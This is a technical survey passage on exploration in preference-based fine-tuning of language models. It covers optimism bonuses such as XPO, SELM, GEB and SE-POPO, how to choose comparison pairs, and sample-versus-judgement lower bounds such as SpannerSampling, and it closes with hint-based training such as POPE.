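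Under reverse KL, GEB's bonus is β times the average of u over reference responses, up to a constant. Here u is any suitable function that decreases as π(y) grows, and no longer a density ratio. The experiments try 2 − π(y), 1/π(y), and 1 + arctanh(1 − π(y)), all of which lower the probability of responses that the reference model produces. Choosing u = 1 − log π(y) gives the bonus of XPO and SELM, so these methods pass the paper's own test for optimism. The paper's criticism therefore applies to how their bonuses were derived, not to the losses people train with.

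In practice, GEB applies the bonus only to rejected responses, so that it doesn't lower the probability of preferred ones. With the first choice of u, this raised the win rate from 79.8% to 81.0% for Mistral under KL. Restricting the bonus this way also makes its effect harder to interpret, because pushing down rejected responses more strongly could improve a model's average answer even if the model never discovers anything new.

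### How much the bonuses help

Xie and colleagues included a small experiment in their May 2024 preprint of the XPO paper, though the conference version is purely theoretical. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for three rounds with β = 0.1 and a fixed reference model. Zhang and colleagues trained Zephyr-7B and Llama-3-8B-Instruct with SELM, replacing the reference model after each round. The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2 after the last round, with GEB's result for comparison.

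| Experiment | Iterative DPO | With bonus |
|---|---|---|
| XPO, Llama 3 8B | 27.3% | 29.4% |
| SELM, Zephyr-7B | 22.2% | 24.3% |
| SELM, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 33.2% | 34.7% |
| GEB with u = 2 − π(y), Llama 3 8B | 25.7% | 28.3% |

All four differences favour the bonus, by 1.5 to 2.6 percentage points. Xie and colleagues warn that changing the random seed alone can shift win rates by 3 to 4 points. After one round, XPO was behind DPO (22.1% against 23.3%), and SELM was level with DPO on Zephyr. XPO finished ahead of DPO on another chat benchmark, Arena-Hard (27.2 against 24.9), and on GSM8K's school mathematics problems (76.0% against 72.9%).

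The tested version of XPO also differs from the one in the theorem. It sampled both responses from the current policy, which can fail at small β, according to the paper. The optimism coefficient α was 0.00001 in the first round, half that in the second and zero in the third. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, training with a very small α behaved like DPO, and a large α made the model too optimistic to perform well.

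GEB's experiments compare the methods directly over three rounds of training with two models. The win rates below compare each model with its starting version, on held-out prompts and under reverse KL.

| Method | Mistral-Instruct-v0.3 | Llama-3-8B-SFT |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative DPO | 78.42% | 73.11% |
| SELM | 77.56% | 74.19% |
| XPO | 79.71% | 72.40% |
| VPO | 78.57% | 71.61% |
| GEB, best variant | 81.00% | 74.98% |

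Each of the three earlier methods beats DPO on one model and loses to it on the other. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* also tested the uncentred bonus. The bonus matched DPO exactly under reverse KL, because the losses are identical. It lowered the win rate in three of four cases under two other divergences, by up to 3.6 points.

For each GEB variant, the researchers reported the best result among several bonus strengths. If five strengths were equally good, picking the best result would still add about 1.5 points for Mistral by chance, given how much DPO's results varied between runs. Their repeated runs are better evidence. Over five runs, the best variants raised the average from 77.5% to 80.6% for Mistral and from 72.9% to 74.6% for Llama, and both differences were statistically significant. But the variant that did best for Llama in this test scored 24.9%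 on AlpacaEval 2, below DPO.

A gain of two or three points in win rate shows that the model's typical answers have improved a little. Finding a rare response to a few prompts would hardly change this average, and small improvements in style across many prompts could produce the whole gain. Measures of variety also changed little. The share of distinct four-word sequences in the sampled text rose from 84.18% with DPO to at most 84.48% with GEB, and the share of distinct single words rose from 1.89% to at most 1.92%. GEB produced more responses with low probability under the reference model, but many small changes of wording can also make text less likely.

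To focus on harder cases, researchers in one experiment started with about 17,000 mathematics problems and removed those that Qwen2.5-7B solved within two attempts, leaving 12,000 for training. They then measured pass@16 on separate tests.

| Test | DPO | GEB, best variant |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 89.80% | 93.00% |
| OlympiadBench | 57.78% | 65.78% |
| AIME 2025 | 23.23% | 29.48% |

These gains are larger, and pass@16 is closer to a measure of discovery than a win rate is. But AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so the gain there is about two problems. The filter also lets through problems of only moderate difficulty, since a model that solves a problem 20% of the time will fail both attempts 64% of the time. Every training pair contained one correct and one incorrect response, so a correct answer had to exist before the model could learn from it. A model can also raise its pass@16 by increasing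 the probability of a correct answer from 1% to 5%, which raises the chance of seeing it in 16 samples from 15% to 56%. A comparison with many more samples from the original model would show whether GEB reached answers that were previously out of range, but the paper doesn't report one.

Its clearest evidence of discovery comes from a simulated bandit with 1,000 responses, in which the best response is rare under the reference model. DPO settled on a worse response, while all three GEB variants found the best one within 5,000 updates of 64 samples each. With only 1,000 options, making the familiar ones less likely soon leaves few others to try. A language model has far too many possible responses for this kind of elimination.

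### Rare responses and uncertain rewards

GEB's condition treats a response as uncertain if the reference model rarely generates it. This is reasonable in the first round, when all the data come from the reference model, but rarity can fail to match uncertainty in several ways.

The rarity of a response is not a reliable guide to how well its reward is understood. A reward model that has seen a few garbled answers may already predict the nonsense string's low reward accurately, even though the string is rare. In the variant of the geometry example where symmetry earns reward, comparisons between ordinary proofs reveal the short proof's reward before anyone has seen it. Two common answers, meanwhile, may differ in a way that judges have rarely had to assess, leaving it unclear which is better, and a bonus based on rarity doesn't encourage comparing them.

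Low probability under a fixed reference model also becomes a worse indicator of reward uncertainty during training. Suppose judges have compared the short proof with ordinary ones a thousand times. Its reward is no longer very uncertain, but its probability under the reference model is still one in a billion. Replacing the reference model with recent checkpoints, which *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* mentions as an option, would make the measure reflect the collected data more closely.

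XPO's full objective handles these cases better than its bonus alone would suggest, because the DPO loss limits the optimism. Suppose β = 0.04 and one candidate policy is the one that would be optimal if the short proof had a reward advantage of 1. Before any comparison involves the proof, this policy fits the data as well as the reference model does, so the bonus makes the learner prefer it. If the proof then wins only 50 of 100 comparisons with ordinary responses, the policy's DPO loss is 12 higher than the reference model's. The bonus over those 100 rounds is worth 429 · α, so the learner rejects this policy if α is below 0.028. The comparisons leave the proof's reference probability unchanged but narrow the set of policies consistent with the data, as optimism requires.

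This works only if the learner can search among all the policies that fit the data, but a few passes of gradient descent search mostly near the current policy. GPT-4 rated text from the GEB models about as coherent as text from DPO models, and the researchers conclude that the bonus leads to responses that are moderately under-represented but still make sense. Such responses are much easier to reach than a proof that the reference model writes once in a billion attempts.

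## Choosing which two responses to compare

Once training has sampled a good response, a judge has to compare it with another one. If the other response is much worse, the result is almost certain in advance, and the learner gains little information.

### How much one comparison reveals

Suppose there are two good proofs, P and Q, and a weak proof that the reference model often writes. P's reward is 6 higher than the weak proof's, and Q's is 7 higher. Under the Bradley–Terry model, P loses to the weak proof about once in 400 comparisons, and Q loses to it about once in 1,100.

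Suppose judges compare each good proof with the weak one 400 times. A learner that picks the proof with fewer losses, and tosses a coin if they tie, will pick Q 69% of the time. Q wins a single direct comparison with P 73% of the time. To pick Q 95% of the time, the learner needs about 7,200 comparisons with the weak proof (3,600 for each good proof), or a majority vote over 11 direct comparisons.

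The difference between P and Q matters because training amplifies it. If P and Q have the same reference probability and β = 0.1, the optimal regularised policy produces Q 22,000 times as often as P. A policy that treats them as equal loses about half a unit of reward.

The weak partner is uninformative because the logistic function flattens out at large reward gaps. Its slope at a gap z is σ(z) · (1 − σ(z)), which is 0.25 at a gap of 0 but only 0.0025 at a gap of 6. An error of 0.1 percentage points in the estimated win rate therefore changes the estimated gap by 0.004 when the gap is 0 and by about 0.4 when it is 6.

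Changing β doesn't help, because judges' choices depend only on the rewards. A large reward advantage lets the optimum favour a rare response under a stronger penalty, but comparing that response with ordinary ones then shows little more than that it is better.

### Where the exp(R) factor comes from

Theorems about preference learning usually bound the error in predicted choices first, because choices are what the learner observes. Regret depends on rewards, so the proof has to convert one kind of error into the other. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, write the conversion roughly as

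reward error ≈ (error in choice probability) / (slope of σ at the reward gap)

In the worst case the gap equals the reward range R, and dividing by the slope means multiplying by e^R + 2 + e^(−R). This factor is about 5 for R = 1, 405 for R = 6 and 22,000 for R = 10. The reward factor in Xiong and colleagues' bound is the square of this expression. The factor exp(2R) in the XPO guarantee of Xie and colleagues has the same source. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* and Wang and colleagues set R = 1, which makes the factor a constant, so it does not appear in their bounds.

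In the example with P and Q, the number of comparisons needed grows only like e^R, because nearly certain choices are also less noisy. The bounds are therefore pessimistic, but the growth is exponential either way.

Gaps as large as 6 are probably uncommon between two responses from the same model. In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) simulated human judges with a reward model trained on real preferences. When the simulator judged the same pair twice, it chose the same response both times in 62% of cases on average. If all pairs had the same reward gap, that gap would be about 1.1. Chen and colleagues are more concerned with very one-sided cases, such as questions with only one correct answer.

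### A partner from the reference model or from the current policy

XPO takes the partner from the reference model because drawing both responses from the current policy can leave too little exploration at small β.

Drawing both responses from the learner's own policy can make its mistakes slow to correct, which is easiest to see without an exploration bonus. Suppose the reference model gives responses A and B half the time each, and the learner wrongly estimates A's reward to be 0.1 higher. With β = 0.01, its policy gives A 22,000 times as often as B. If both responses come from this policy, only about one pair in 11,000 contains both A and B, and the rest compare a response with itself. If one response comes from the reference model instead, about half of the pairs contain both, and the learner can soon correct its mistake.

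Chen and colleagues object that a weak partner makes the current policy win almost every comparison, even when its responses are far from the best. The learner then gets little information about how to improve them. A useful partner would write different responses of similar quality, which neither rule guarantees. The XPO guarantee does allow other partners, including any fixed policy and some changing ones, such as a policy picked at random from all those trained so far.

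### A partner that improves in stages

Chen and colleagues' own algorithm is called Self-Exploring Preference-Incentive Online Preference Optimization (SE-POPO). It replaces the partner at intervals:

1. The first partner is the reference model. It stays fixed for an interval of T rounds.
2. In each round, the current policy writes one response, the partner writes another, and a judge chooses between them.
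3. The next policy maximises the DPO log-likelihood of all choices in the interval, plus a bonus

   α · E[ σ( β · log( π(y)/π_ref(y) ) − β · log( π(y′)/π_ref(y′) ) ) ]

   where y comes from π and y′ from the partner.
4. At the end of the interval, a random mixture of its policies becomes the new partner. Training starts again from the reference model, which also remains the reference for the KL penalty.
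5. After about R intervals, the algorithm returns the mixture from the last one.

The bonus is the policy's prediction of how often it will beat the partner. XPO's bonus instead favours estimates with a high best achievable value. Suppose an untried response could be either 6 or 7 units better than the partner's. A reward-based bonus can favour the higher estimate by a full unit, but the preference-based one favours it by at most 0.0016. The learner therefore has less incentive to pursue a difference that comparisons with this partner can hardly reveal.

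Within an interval, Chen and colleagues bound how far the current policy's win rate against the partner falls below the best policy's. Apart from a term proportional to β, this gap, averaged over T rounds, shrinks roughly like √(d/T), with no exponential factor, where d is the number of features that determine choice probabilities.

A lemma then converts the difference in win rates into a difference in reward. Let y* be the best response, y the policy's response and y′ the partner's. If y is at most 1 unit better than y′, then

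r(y*) − r(y) ≤ 20R · ( P(y* beats y′) − P(y beats y′) )

The proof uses the fact that y beats y′ at most 73% of the time. If y* beats y′ more than 80% of the time, the two win rates differ by at least 5 percentage points, so the right-hand side is at least R, which is the most any response can fall short by. Otherwise, either the win rates still differ by at least 5 points, or all the reward gaps lie where the logistic function is steep, so a small difference in win rates implies a small difference in reward.

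If y is more than 1 unit better than y′, the lemma doesn't apply, but the new policy is then a much better partner for the next interval. Each interval therefore either ends near the optimum or, with high probability, improves the partner by more than 1 unit, so about R intervals are enough.

Suppose that each policy always gives the same response, and that every interval leaves the new policy's win rate 1 percentage point below the best response's. The first partner falls 6 units short of the best response.

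| Interval | Best response beats partner | New policy beats partner | New policy's shortfall in reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.75% | 98.75% | 1.63 |
| 2 | 83.6% | 82.6% | 0.07 |
| 3 | 51.8% | 50.8% | 0.04 |

With the first partner throughout, the shortfall would fall to 0.07 only if the policy's win rate came within 0.02 percentage points of the best response's.

Leaving out logarithms and constants, SE-POPO needs about

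d · R⁷ · log N / ε²

comparisons to come within ε of the best plain reward, where N is the number of candidate reward functions. For R = 5, R⁷ is about 78,000, whereas the factor exp(4R) for XPO is 485 million. So exponential dependence on R isn't intrinsic to Bradley–Terry feedback after all.

The theorem assumes that choice probabilities are weighted sums of known features, which does not fit well with the nonlinear logistic function in the Bradley–Terry model. An appendix extends the result using a more general complexity measure, similar in purpose to the eluder dimension.

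The theorem also requires β to shrink faster than 1/√T. Otherwise, there is an extra error on the order of β · R³ times the KL divergence of the best policy from the reference model. This divergence is 20.7 for the one-in-a-billion proof, so with β = 0.1 and R = 1, the extra error is about 2, ignoring constants, which exceeds the reward range. SE-POPO therefore avoids the exponential growth in the number of comparisons in a setting where the penalty is too weak to keep the policy close to the reference model.

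### Testing the choice of partner

Chen and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for three rounds with β = 0.1, using a reward model as the judge. The table shows results after the last round.

| Measure | Iterative DPO | XPO | SE-POPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate, held-out prompts from the training set's source | 72.4% | 73.0% | 73.3% |
| Win rate, AlpacaEval prompts, same judge | 91.3% | 91.8% | 92.4% |
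| Length-corrected win rate, AlpacaEval 2 | 36.1% | 38.2% | 40.1% |
| Average response length, AlpacaEval 2 | 2,257 | 2,346 | 2,358 |

These runs don't test the staged partner. All three methods drew both responses from the latest model and replaced the reference model after each round, so they differed only in the bonus. The bonus was simplified to only lower the probability of the partner's responses, because sampling new responses during every update was too slow. The researchers also chose the bonus strengths for XPO and SE-POPO by their performance on AlpacaEval, which favours both methods over DPO on that benchmark.

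A separate experiment does vary the partner. It uses iterative DPO without a bonus and draws the second response either from the latest policy or from the initial model. After the third round, the win rate against the initial model was 91.2% with the latest policy as partner and 89.4% with the initial model. The average rewards differed much more, at −0.02 and −2.63. (The paper's table prints these two rewards the other way round, but its main results and its discussion both indicate that the labels are swapped.)

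The flattening of the logistic function predicts a small difference in win rate alongside a large difference in reward. But using the initial model as the partner also means that half of the training responses come from an outdated model. The experiment can't separate this effect from the effect of getting less information from each comparison.

### Choosing pairs by reward uncertainty

Another approach is to sample many candidate responses and pick the two whose comparison would be most useful. Dwaracherla and colleagues drew 100 candidates per prompt from Gemini Nano, a small language model they did not update. To estimate uncertainty about the reward, they trained ten small reward networks on top of the model's internal representation of each response. The networks' predictions differ most where the data leave the reward uncertain.

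The researchers compared two ways of using this disagreement. Infomax picks the pair for which the predicted choice probabilities vary most across the networks. Double Thompson sampling picks a network at random and takes the candidate it scores highest, then repeats this until it gets a different candidate to complete the pair.

Infomax tends to avoid pairing a response with a much weaker one, because the networks' predicted win rates then differ little. If their estimates of the reward gap range from 5 to 7, their predicted win rates range only from 99.3% to 99.9%. An equally wide range of estimates, from −1 to 1, gives predictions from 27% to 73%.

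Double Thompson sampling needed about 3,000 comparisons to match the performance that random pairs reached after 30,000. Infomax did very well at first but later fell far behind. Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest that it kept choosing comparisons that gave information about responses already known to be poor. In one case, the simulated judge preferred the better of two responses only 57.5% of the time. A method with a single reward estimate settled on the worse response, while double Thompson sampling's estimates stayed uncertain long enough for it to correct its initial mistake.

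Asghari and colleagues, some of whom worked on the 2024 paper, also update the language model. They use 100 reward networks and apply the infomax rule to 16 candidates from the current policy. When a prompt asked whether a passage was positive or negative, the least informative pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral." The method did better than their online baseline, which picked two of the 16 candidates at random. Infomax may work better here than in the earlier study because the policy keeps improving and produces fewer poor candidates. The paper's projected thousandfold reduction in labels is an extrapolation, and all its judgements come from a simulator.

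Other results are less favourable to choosing the most uncertain comparison. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) drew candidate responses from 30 open-weight models, used a large language model as the judge, and proposed two methods for choosing pairs with a large predicted difference in quality. One method randomly samples two reward estimates and pairs the response that scores highest under the first with the response that scores lowest under the second. The other picks the pair in which one response could plausibly beat the other by the widest margin. Datasets built with these methods produced better fine-tuned models than datasets built with infomax or double Thompson sampling, and matched or beat earlier datasets with as little as one-sixth of the labels.

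This is compatible with the argument against weak partners, because comparisons can serve different purposes. A pair with a reward gap of 6 reveals little about the exact rewards, but its label is almost always correct, which helps DPO move in the right direction. A wide gap can also be informative when responses share features. If reward is proportional to one feature, such as the use of symmetry in a proof, the best gap for estimating that feature's weight is about 2.4, at which the better response wins 92% of the time. Kim and colleagues favour wide contrasts in their designed comparisons for the same reason.

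*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found little benefit from selecting pairs in online DPO. The selection method tested first picks the prompts on which the policy's responses vary most, then the pairs with the largest difference in DPO's implied rewards. Across models of up to 7 billion parameters and several judges, it gave no consistent improvement in win rate over random pairs, and each cycle of labelling and updating took about 20 times as long. The researchers suggest that the current policy's responses are already informative enough for random pairs to work well.

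Selection did help in one case where training was unstable. When Gemma-2B was trained to avoid harmful answers, random pairs lowered its average score on general benchmarks by 9.6 points with one judge and 12.4 with another, because some runs collapsed. Selected pairs left the score almost unchanged. However, the study tested only one selection method, which favours pairs with large reward differences, so the result is weak evidence about infomax.

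### Selection needs candidates

All of these methods choose among responses that a model has already written. If a model writes the short geometry proof once in a billion attempts, a set of 16 candidates contains it about once in 60 million prompts, and a set of 100 about once in 10 million. Even a perfect selection rule can send the proof to the judge only when it is among the candidates.

Drawing candidates from 30 models can help if one of them writes the short proof more often. But better data only improve the reward estimate, so the reach bound still applies.

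## The computing cost of finding rare responses

Choosing comparisons well reduces the number of judgements needed, but the learner must still generate the responses to compare. Foster and colleagues studied how far exploration can reduce both judgements and sampling when a learner can obtain responses only by sampling from a model. They prove that well-designed exploration can keep the number of judgements small even when the best response is rare. In the worst case, however, every algorithm must generate enough samples to find that response.

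### Separate budgets for samples and judgements

In this setting, the learner has no list of possible responses. It sends a prompt to the model and receives one response, along with d numerical features that describe it. This counts as one sample. The learner may then ask for the response's reward, which counts as one judgement, or discard the response, so samples can far outnumber judgements.

A learner with weak access can sample only from the reference model, while one with strong access can sample from any policy in the class it is training. The lower bounds hold even for strong access, and the algorithms need only weak access. The judgements are noisy numerical ratings. The main algorithm also works with pairwise preferences, but the number of judgements it needs then grows exponentially with the reward range R.

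The class consists of linear softmax policies, which have the form

π_θ(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp( ⟨θ, φ(x, y)⟩ / β )

Here φ(x, y) is the list of features, θ is a list of weights, and ⟨θ, φ⟩ is the weighted sum. If the reward is a weighted sum of the features, the regularised optimum belongs to this class.

A linear softmax policy resembles a language model in which training changes only the last layer, so the features stay fixed. Ordinary training changes the features too, although Foster and colleagues cite some evidence that fine-tuning behaves approximately like this simpler model. The policy also assigns probabilities to whole responses, but a language model writes one token at a time, and the corresponding probabilities for each token don't always have an equally simple form.

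### A response that only sampling can reveal

Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1, there are Y possible responses, and the coverage coefficient is at most C. To come within 1/4 of the best value of J with a probability of 3/4, any algorithm needs either Y/8 judgements or, apart from a constant factor, at least this many samples:

min( C, exp(1/(2β)), exp(β²d/2) )

Making Y/8 judgements is infeasible for text because Y is extremely large. If d is at least 1/β³, the last term never determines the minimum, so the bound is the smaller of the coverage coefficient and exp(1/(2β)). The paper summarises this exponential as exp(R/β), omitting the factor of 2.

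The proof uses a single prompt. The reference model nearly always gives an ordinary response, but with probability p, the larger of 1/C and exp(−1/(2β)), it gives a hidden one. The hidden response has a reward of 1, and its feature vector is a random unit vector θ*. All other responses have zero reward and zero features, so the learner sees only zeros until the hidden response appears.

The learner could guess which response is hidden and ask for its reward, but each guess is right with probability only 1/(Y − 1). It could sample from the reference model, which produces the hidden response with probability p per draw. Or it could choose weights θ and sample from π_θ to try to make the hidden response more common. These weights multiply the odds of the hidden response by exp(⟨θ, θ*⟩/β), which is more than e only if ⟨θ, θ*⟩ exceeds β. If the learner chooses θ without knowing θ*, this happens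 with probability at most exp(−β²d/2).

With β = 0.024 and 72,000 features, this probability is about one in a billion, so guessing a good policy is no easier than drawing the geometry proof from the reference model. 72,000 features isn't extreme if d counts every weight in a language model's last layer, which can have tens of millions.

Few judgements are needed here, since a single one identifies the hidden response once it appears. With numerical rewards, XPO needs a number of judgements proportional to d²/ε², regardless of coverage. But its bonus uses the log-probability of a reference response, and calculating this requires a sum over all possible responses. Samples give no information about the hidden response's share of that sum until they include that response. XPO's guarantee does not count the computation needed to find it.

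The construction depends on ordinary responses having uninformative features, so it doesn't cover cases like the symmetry example, where a learner with strong access soon finds the short proof by comparing ordinary proofs.

### How SpannerSampling saves judgements

Foster and colleagues propose SpannerSampling, an algorithm that draws many responses so that it needs fewer judgements. It first builds a "spanner", a small set of response pairs whose features differ in as many relevant directions as possible.

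1. For each prompt, the algorithm draws pairs of responses from the reference model. For each pair it calculates v, the difference between the two lists of features, and the uncertainty

   √( vᵀ Σ⁻¹ v ), where Σ = λI + (sum of uuᵀ over the differences u already in the spanner)

   and λI is a small constant matrix that makes Σ invertible. The uncertainty is large if v points in a direction that the spanner barely covers.
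2. If the uncertainty exceeds a threshold ν, the algorithm asks for both rewards, adds the pair to the spanner and moves on to the next prompt. It discards other pairs without a judgement, up to a fixed number per prompt.
3. Once the spanner is complete, the exploration phase begins. In each round, the algorithm fits the weights θ to all observed reward differences by least squares.
4. It draws one response y′ from the reference model and another response y from a policy tilted towards high estimated reward. It asks for both rewards and adds them to the data.
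5. At the end, it returns one of the exploration policies at random.

In the geometry example, the feature difference between two ordinary proofs with the same features is zero, so the algorithm never sends such a pair to the judge. When the short proof finally appears, its features are new, so the algorithm sends the pair containing it to the judge. By then the algorithm may have drawn a billion responses, almost none of which needed judging.

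The spanner stays small because each new pair makes similar pairs less uncertain. Each pair adds at least ν² to a running total of squared uncertainties, and the total after n pairs can't exceed about 2d · log(1 + n/(λd)). The spanner therefore contains at most on the order of d/ν² pairs, up to logarithmic factors, however many samples the algorithm draws.

Leaving out constants and logarithms, the algorithm comes within ε of the best value of J with

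judgements = R² · d² / ( β · min(ε, β) )

samples = C · (R²/β²) · (judgements)²

where C is now the coverage coefficient itself. With ten features, R = 1 and β = ε = 0.04, the formula gives 62,500 judgements. For the one-in-a-billion proof, C is 986 million, and the bound on samples is about 2 × 10²¹. The lower bound is far smaller, so the two agree only in that both grow with C.

Running the finished policy also takes about C draws from the reference model per answer, which is nearly a billion here. Another model could perhaps learn to imitate the answers, but the theorem doesn't cover this step.

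### Exploring outside the trained class

The tilted policy in step 4 is not a linear softmax policy. It gives y a probability proportional to

π_ref(y|x) · exp( g(y, y′)/β )

where g(y, y′) is the estimated reward advantage of y over y′ if the pair's uncertainty is at most ν, and zero otherwise. An uncertain response therefore gets no extra probability, the opposite of optimism. The spanner has already searched for unusual responses, so this phase can afford to be cautious.

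The algorithm samples from the tilted policy by rejection sampling. It accepts each draw from the reference model with a probability proportional to exp(g/β). The number of draws needed depends on the largest factor by which the tilted policy raises any response's probability. Without the cutoff, an error in the estimated reward could make a nonsense string more likely under the tilted policy, which in the earlier example with β = 0.04 would multiply the number of draws by about 73.

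With the cutoff, the estimated advantage is within about β of the true one where it matters. An error of β changes exp(g/β) by at most a factor of e, so the computation needed stays close to what sampling from the true optimum would require. To set the acceptance rate, the algorithm needs an upper limit on C in advance, which nobody would know in practice.

### Why a better training objective isn't enough

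Foster and colleagues call an algorithm "proper" if every response it sends to the judge is a direct sample from some policy in the trained class, as in online DPO and XPO. SpannerSampling is improper even in its first phase, because it filters the reference model's samples before sending them to the judge.

They prove that no proper algorithm can guarantee both a polynomial number of judgements and a running time polynomial in d, 1/ε and exp(1/β). The proof assumes the randomised Exponential Time Hypothesis, which is stronger than P ≠ NP. Under this hypothesis, even algorithms that use random choices need time exponential in the number of variables to decide whether a logical formula made of three-part conditions can be true.

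The proof treats exploration as a logic problem. Each response, except a useless null response, stands for a clause, which is a list of k conditions that must all hold. The weights θ assign true or false to each variable. Unless θ satisfies many clauses, π_θ gives the null response nearly all the time. A proper algorithm must send these null responses to the judge, so a polynomial number of judgements is too few to find a useful response by chance. The algorithm must therefore choose a θ that nearly solves the logic problem, and finding one is intractable under the hypothesis. SpannerSampling avoids this problem by drawing many responses and discarding the null ones before they are judged.

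The table compares the guarantees for rewards between 0 and 1 in the worst case, leaving out constants and logarithms.

| Method | Judgements | Samples | Running time polynomial in d and exp(1/β)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online DPO | Grow with C | Grow with C | Yes |
| XPO | d²/ε² | At least of the order of C | No, under the hypothesis |
| SpannerSampling | d²/(β · min(ε, β)) | C times a polynomial | Yes |

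This answers a question Xie and colleagues left open, but it doesn't mean bonuses fail on typical problems. It also doesn't cover methods that generate several candidates and choose which to compare, as Asghari and colleagues' does.

Good coverage doesn't guarantee fast training either. In *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied REINFORCE, a basic method that raises the probability of sampled responses in proportion to their reward. They constructed a problem in which the starting model gives the best response at least one time in six. Training can still push that response's probability close to zero while the average reward rises, and then needs a number of steps exponential in 1/√ε to recover. This happens even with exact gradients, so sampling noise isn't the cause, and a KL penalty towards the starting model doesn't prevent it. Drawing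 about six responses from the starting model and keeping the best one would usually solve the same problem.

### Searching one step at a time

So far, the learner has treated each response as a whole. It can also restart the language model from an unfinished response and sample a different continuation, which can greatly reduce the search.

Suppose the short proof has 30 steps, and the reference model gets each one right half the time. It then writes the whole proof about once in a billion attempts. An optimal policy that nearly always writes the proof makes it about a billion times as likely, so the coverage coefficient for whole responses is about 2³⁰. The same policy makes each correct step at most twice as likely. The token-level coverage coefficient is the largest such ratio for a single step, given the steps before it, so here it is 2. If a checker could confirm each correct step, finding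 the proof would take about 60 attempts at single steps on average.

Foster and colleagues turn this idea into a multi-turn version of SpannerSampling. It works backwards from the last step, collects informative partial responses, and estimates the value each possible next step leads to. The number of samples is polynomial in the token-level coefficient, the number of features and the response length. They describe the algorithm as a proof of concept because this polynomial is much worse than SpannerSampling's.

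The saving disappears if the difficulty is concentrated in one step. If 29 steps are routine and one requires an idea that the reference model produces once in a billion attempts, the token-level coefficient is also about a billion. The theorem further assumes that the optimal policy is a linear softmax at every step, so simple features must predict the eventual value of a partial response. Linear rewards for whole responses don't guarantee this.

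*On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* (2026) proves lower bounds showing that the computation needed can grow exponentially with response length, even when a learner can sample the next token after any partial response and query a reward model there. This can happen unless the reward model has a small Bellman error, meaning that its score for a partial response agrees closely with its scores for the continuations.

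Feedback on intermediate steps can provide the missing guidance. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) compares outcome rewards, which check only the finished response, with process rewards, which check it after every token. With k possible tokens and responses of length N, the worst-case number of reward queries grows like k^N for outcome rewards but only like N · k for process rewards. For k = 32 and N = 128, k^N is more than 10¹⁹² and N · k is 4,096.

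In one simulation, the starting model had a probability below 10⁻¹² of giving the correct response in four of 32 groups of prompts. Training with outcome rewards left that probability near zero in all four groups, while training with process rewards raised the average across the four. However, the process rewards were perfectly accurate, which is hard to achieve for a new proof.

SpannerSampling needs few judgements because it assumes that reward is a weighted sum of features, so judging one response gives information about others. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu's setting requires exponentially many reward queries because only one exact response earns any reward, and even a nearly correct one earns nothing.

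### Choosing unusual samples in practice

In *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025) tested the idea behind the spanner on real models. They averaged the model's last-layer activations for each response and used the result as its features. From a large pool of responses, their method repeatedly picked the one whose features differed most from those already chosen, using the same kind of uncertainty measure as SpannerSampling.

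With Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, this improved efficiency, measured by the number of answers checked before finding a correct one, by over 50% on four tasks in mathematics and programming. Weaker models gained nothing or did worse, perhaps because their activations describe the answers less well. The largest reduction in checks came from a test on protein sequences, which used computer predictions instead of laboratory checks. Diverse selection needed 6.7 checks on average to find a plausible protein, compared with 240 for random selection. But the researchers first generated 2,048 sequences for each length, and they note that selecting from a pool doesn't reduce computing compared with ordinary sampling. As in the theorem, the method needs fewer judgements but more samples.

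Another method steers each token towards unusual responses, which removes the need for a pool. On 200 hard mathematics problems, it solved fewer problems than ordinary sampling at small budgets and more once the budget exceeded roughly 512 to 640 samples per problem. Each token required at least one extra pass through the model, so the number of samples understates the computation used.

Adding the uncertainty measure to the reward during training also helped. On the AIME 2024 competition, the resulting 7-billion-parameter model solved as many problems with 80 attempts each as a model trained with GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, did with 256. The hardness theorem applies to such methods because the bonus changes the training objective, but it doesn't rule out gains on ordinary problems. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026)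 applies a similar bonus to preference pairs, favouring those whose features differ from those of past comparisons.

### Responses that don't come from sampling alone

The lower bound counts only samples from the model, but training can also draw on human solutions, search programs and other models. A mathematician who writes down the short proof ends the search. A partial hint can also help. In the 30-step example, supplying the first 20 steps raises the chance of completing the proof from one in a billion to one in 1,024.

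*POPE* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) tested such hints on mathematics problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed in all 128 attempts. Ordinary reinforcement learning made only about 6% of these solvable. Rewarding more random token choices, together with a KL penalty, didn't help, and the model's output became increasingly random. The POPE method instead gives the model the beginning of a human solution as a hint and tells it to continue. The researchers chose the shortest beginning from which the model succeeded at least once, and trained on equal numbers of problems with and without hints.

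The trained model solved 10% more of the hard problems without hints when given 16 attempts. On competition problems, its success rate was up to 58% with one attempt, compared with 48% for the original model, and up to 83% with 16 attempts, compared with 77%. Training directly on the human solutions worked less well because it disrupted the model's own way of reasoning.

In another test, the researchers told the model not to repeat or revisit the hint, and it did better on problems with hints but worse on those without. This suggests that the benefit carries over to problems without hints because going back over the supplied steps helps the model learn to reach similar points by itself.

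Other methods use different hints. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) has the model continue from the beginnings of correct solutions that the current policy did not write. *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (2026) turns a reference solution into a hint that describes the approach without giving the final answer. Both let training reach correct answers that the model would almost never sample without help.

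The lower bound therefore poorly describes training on problems with known solutions. It is more relevant to unsolved problems, for which no one can write the hint. Failing 128 times also doesn't show that a correct answer is extremely rare, since a model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts would have an 88% chance of failing all 128.

Hints don't remove the limit set by the objective either, but Qu and colleagues trained without a KL penalty by default, so that limit didn't apply in their default setup.

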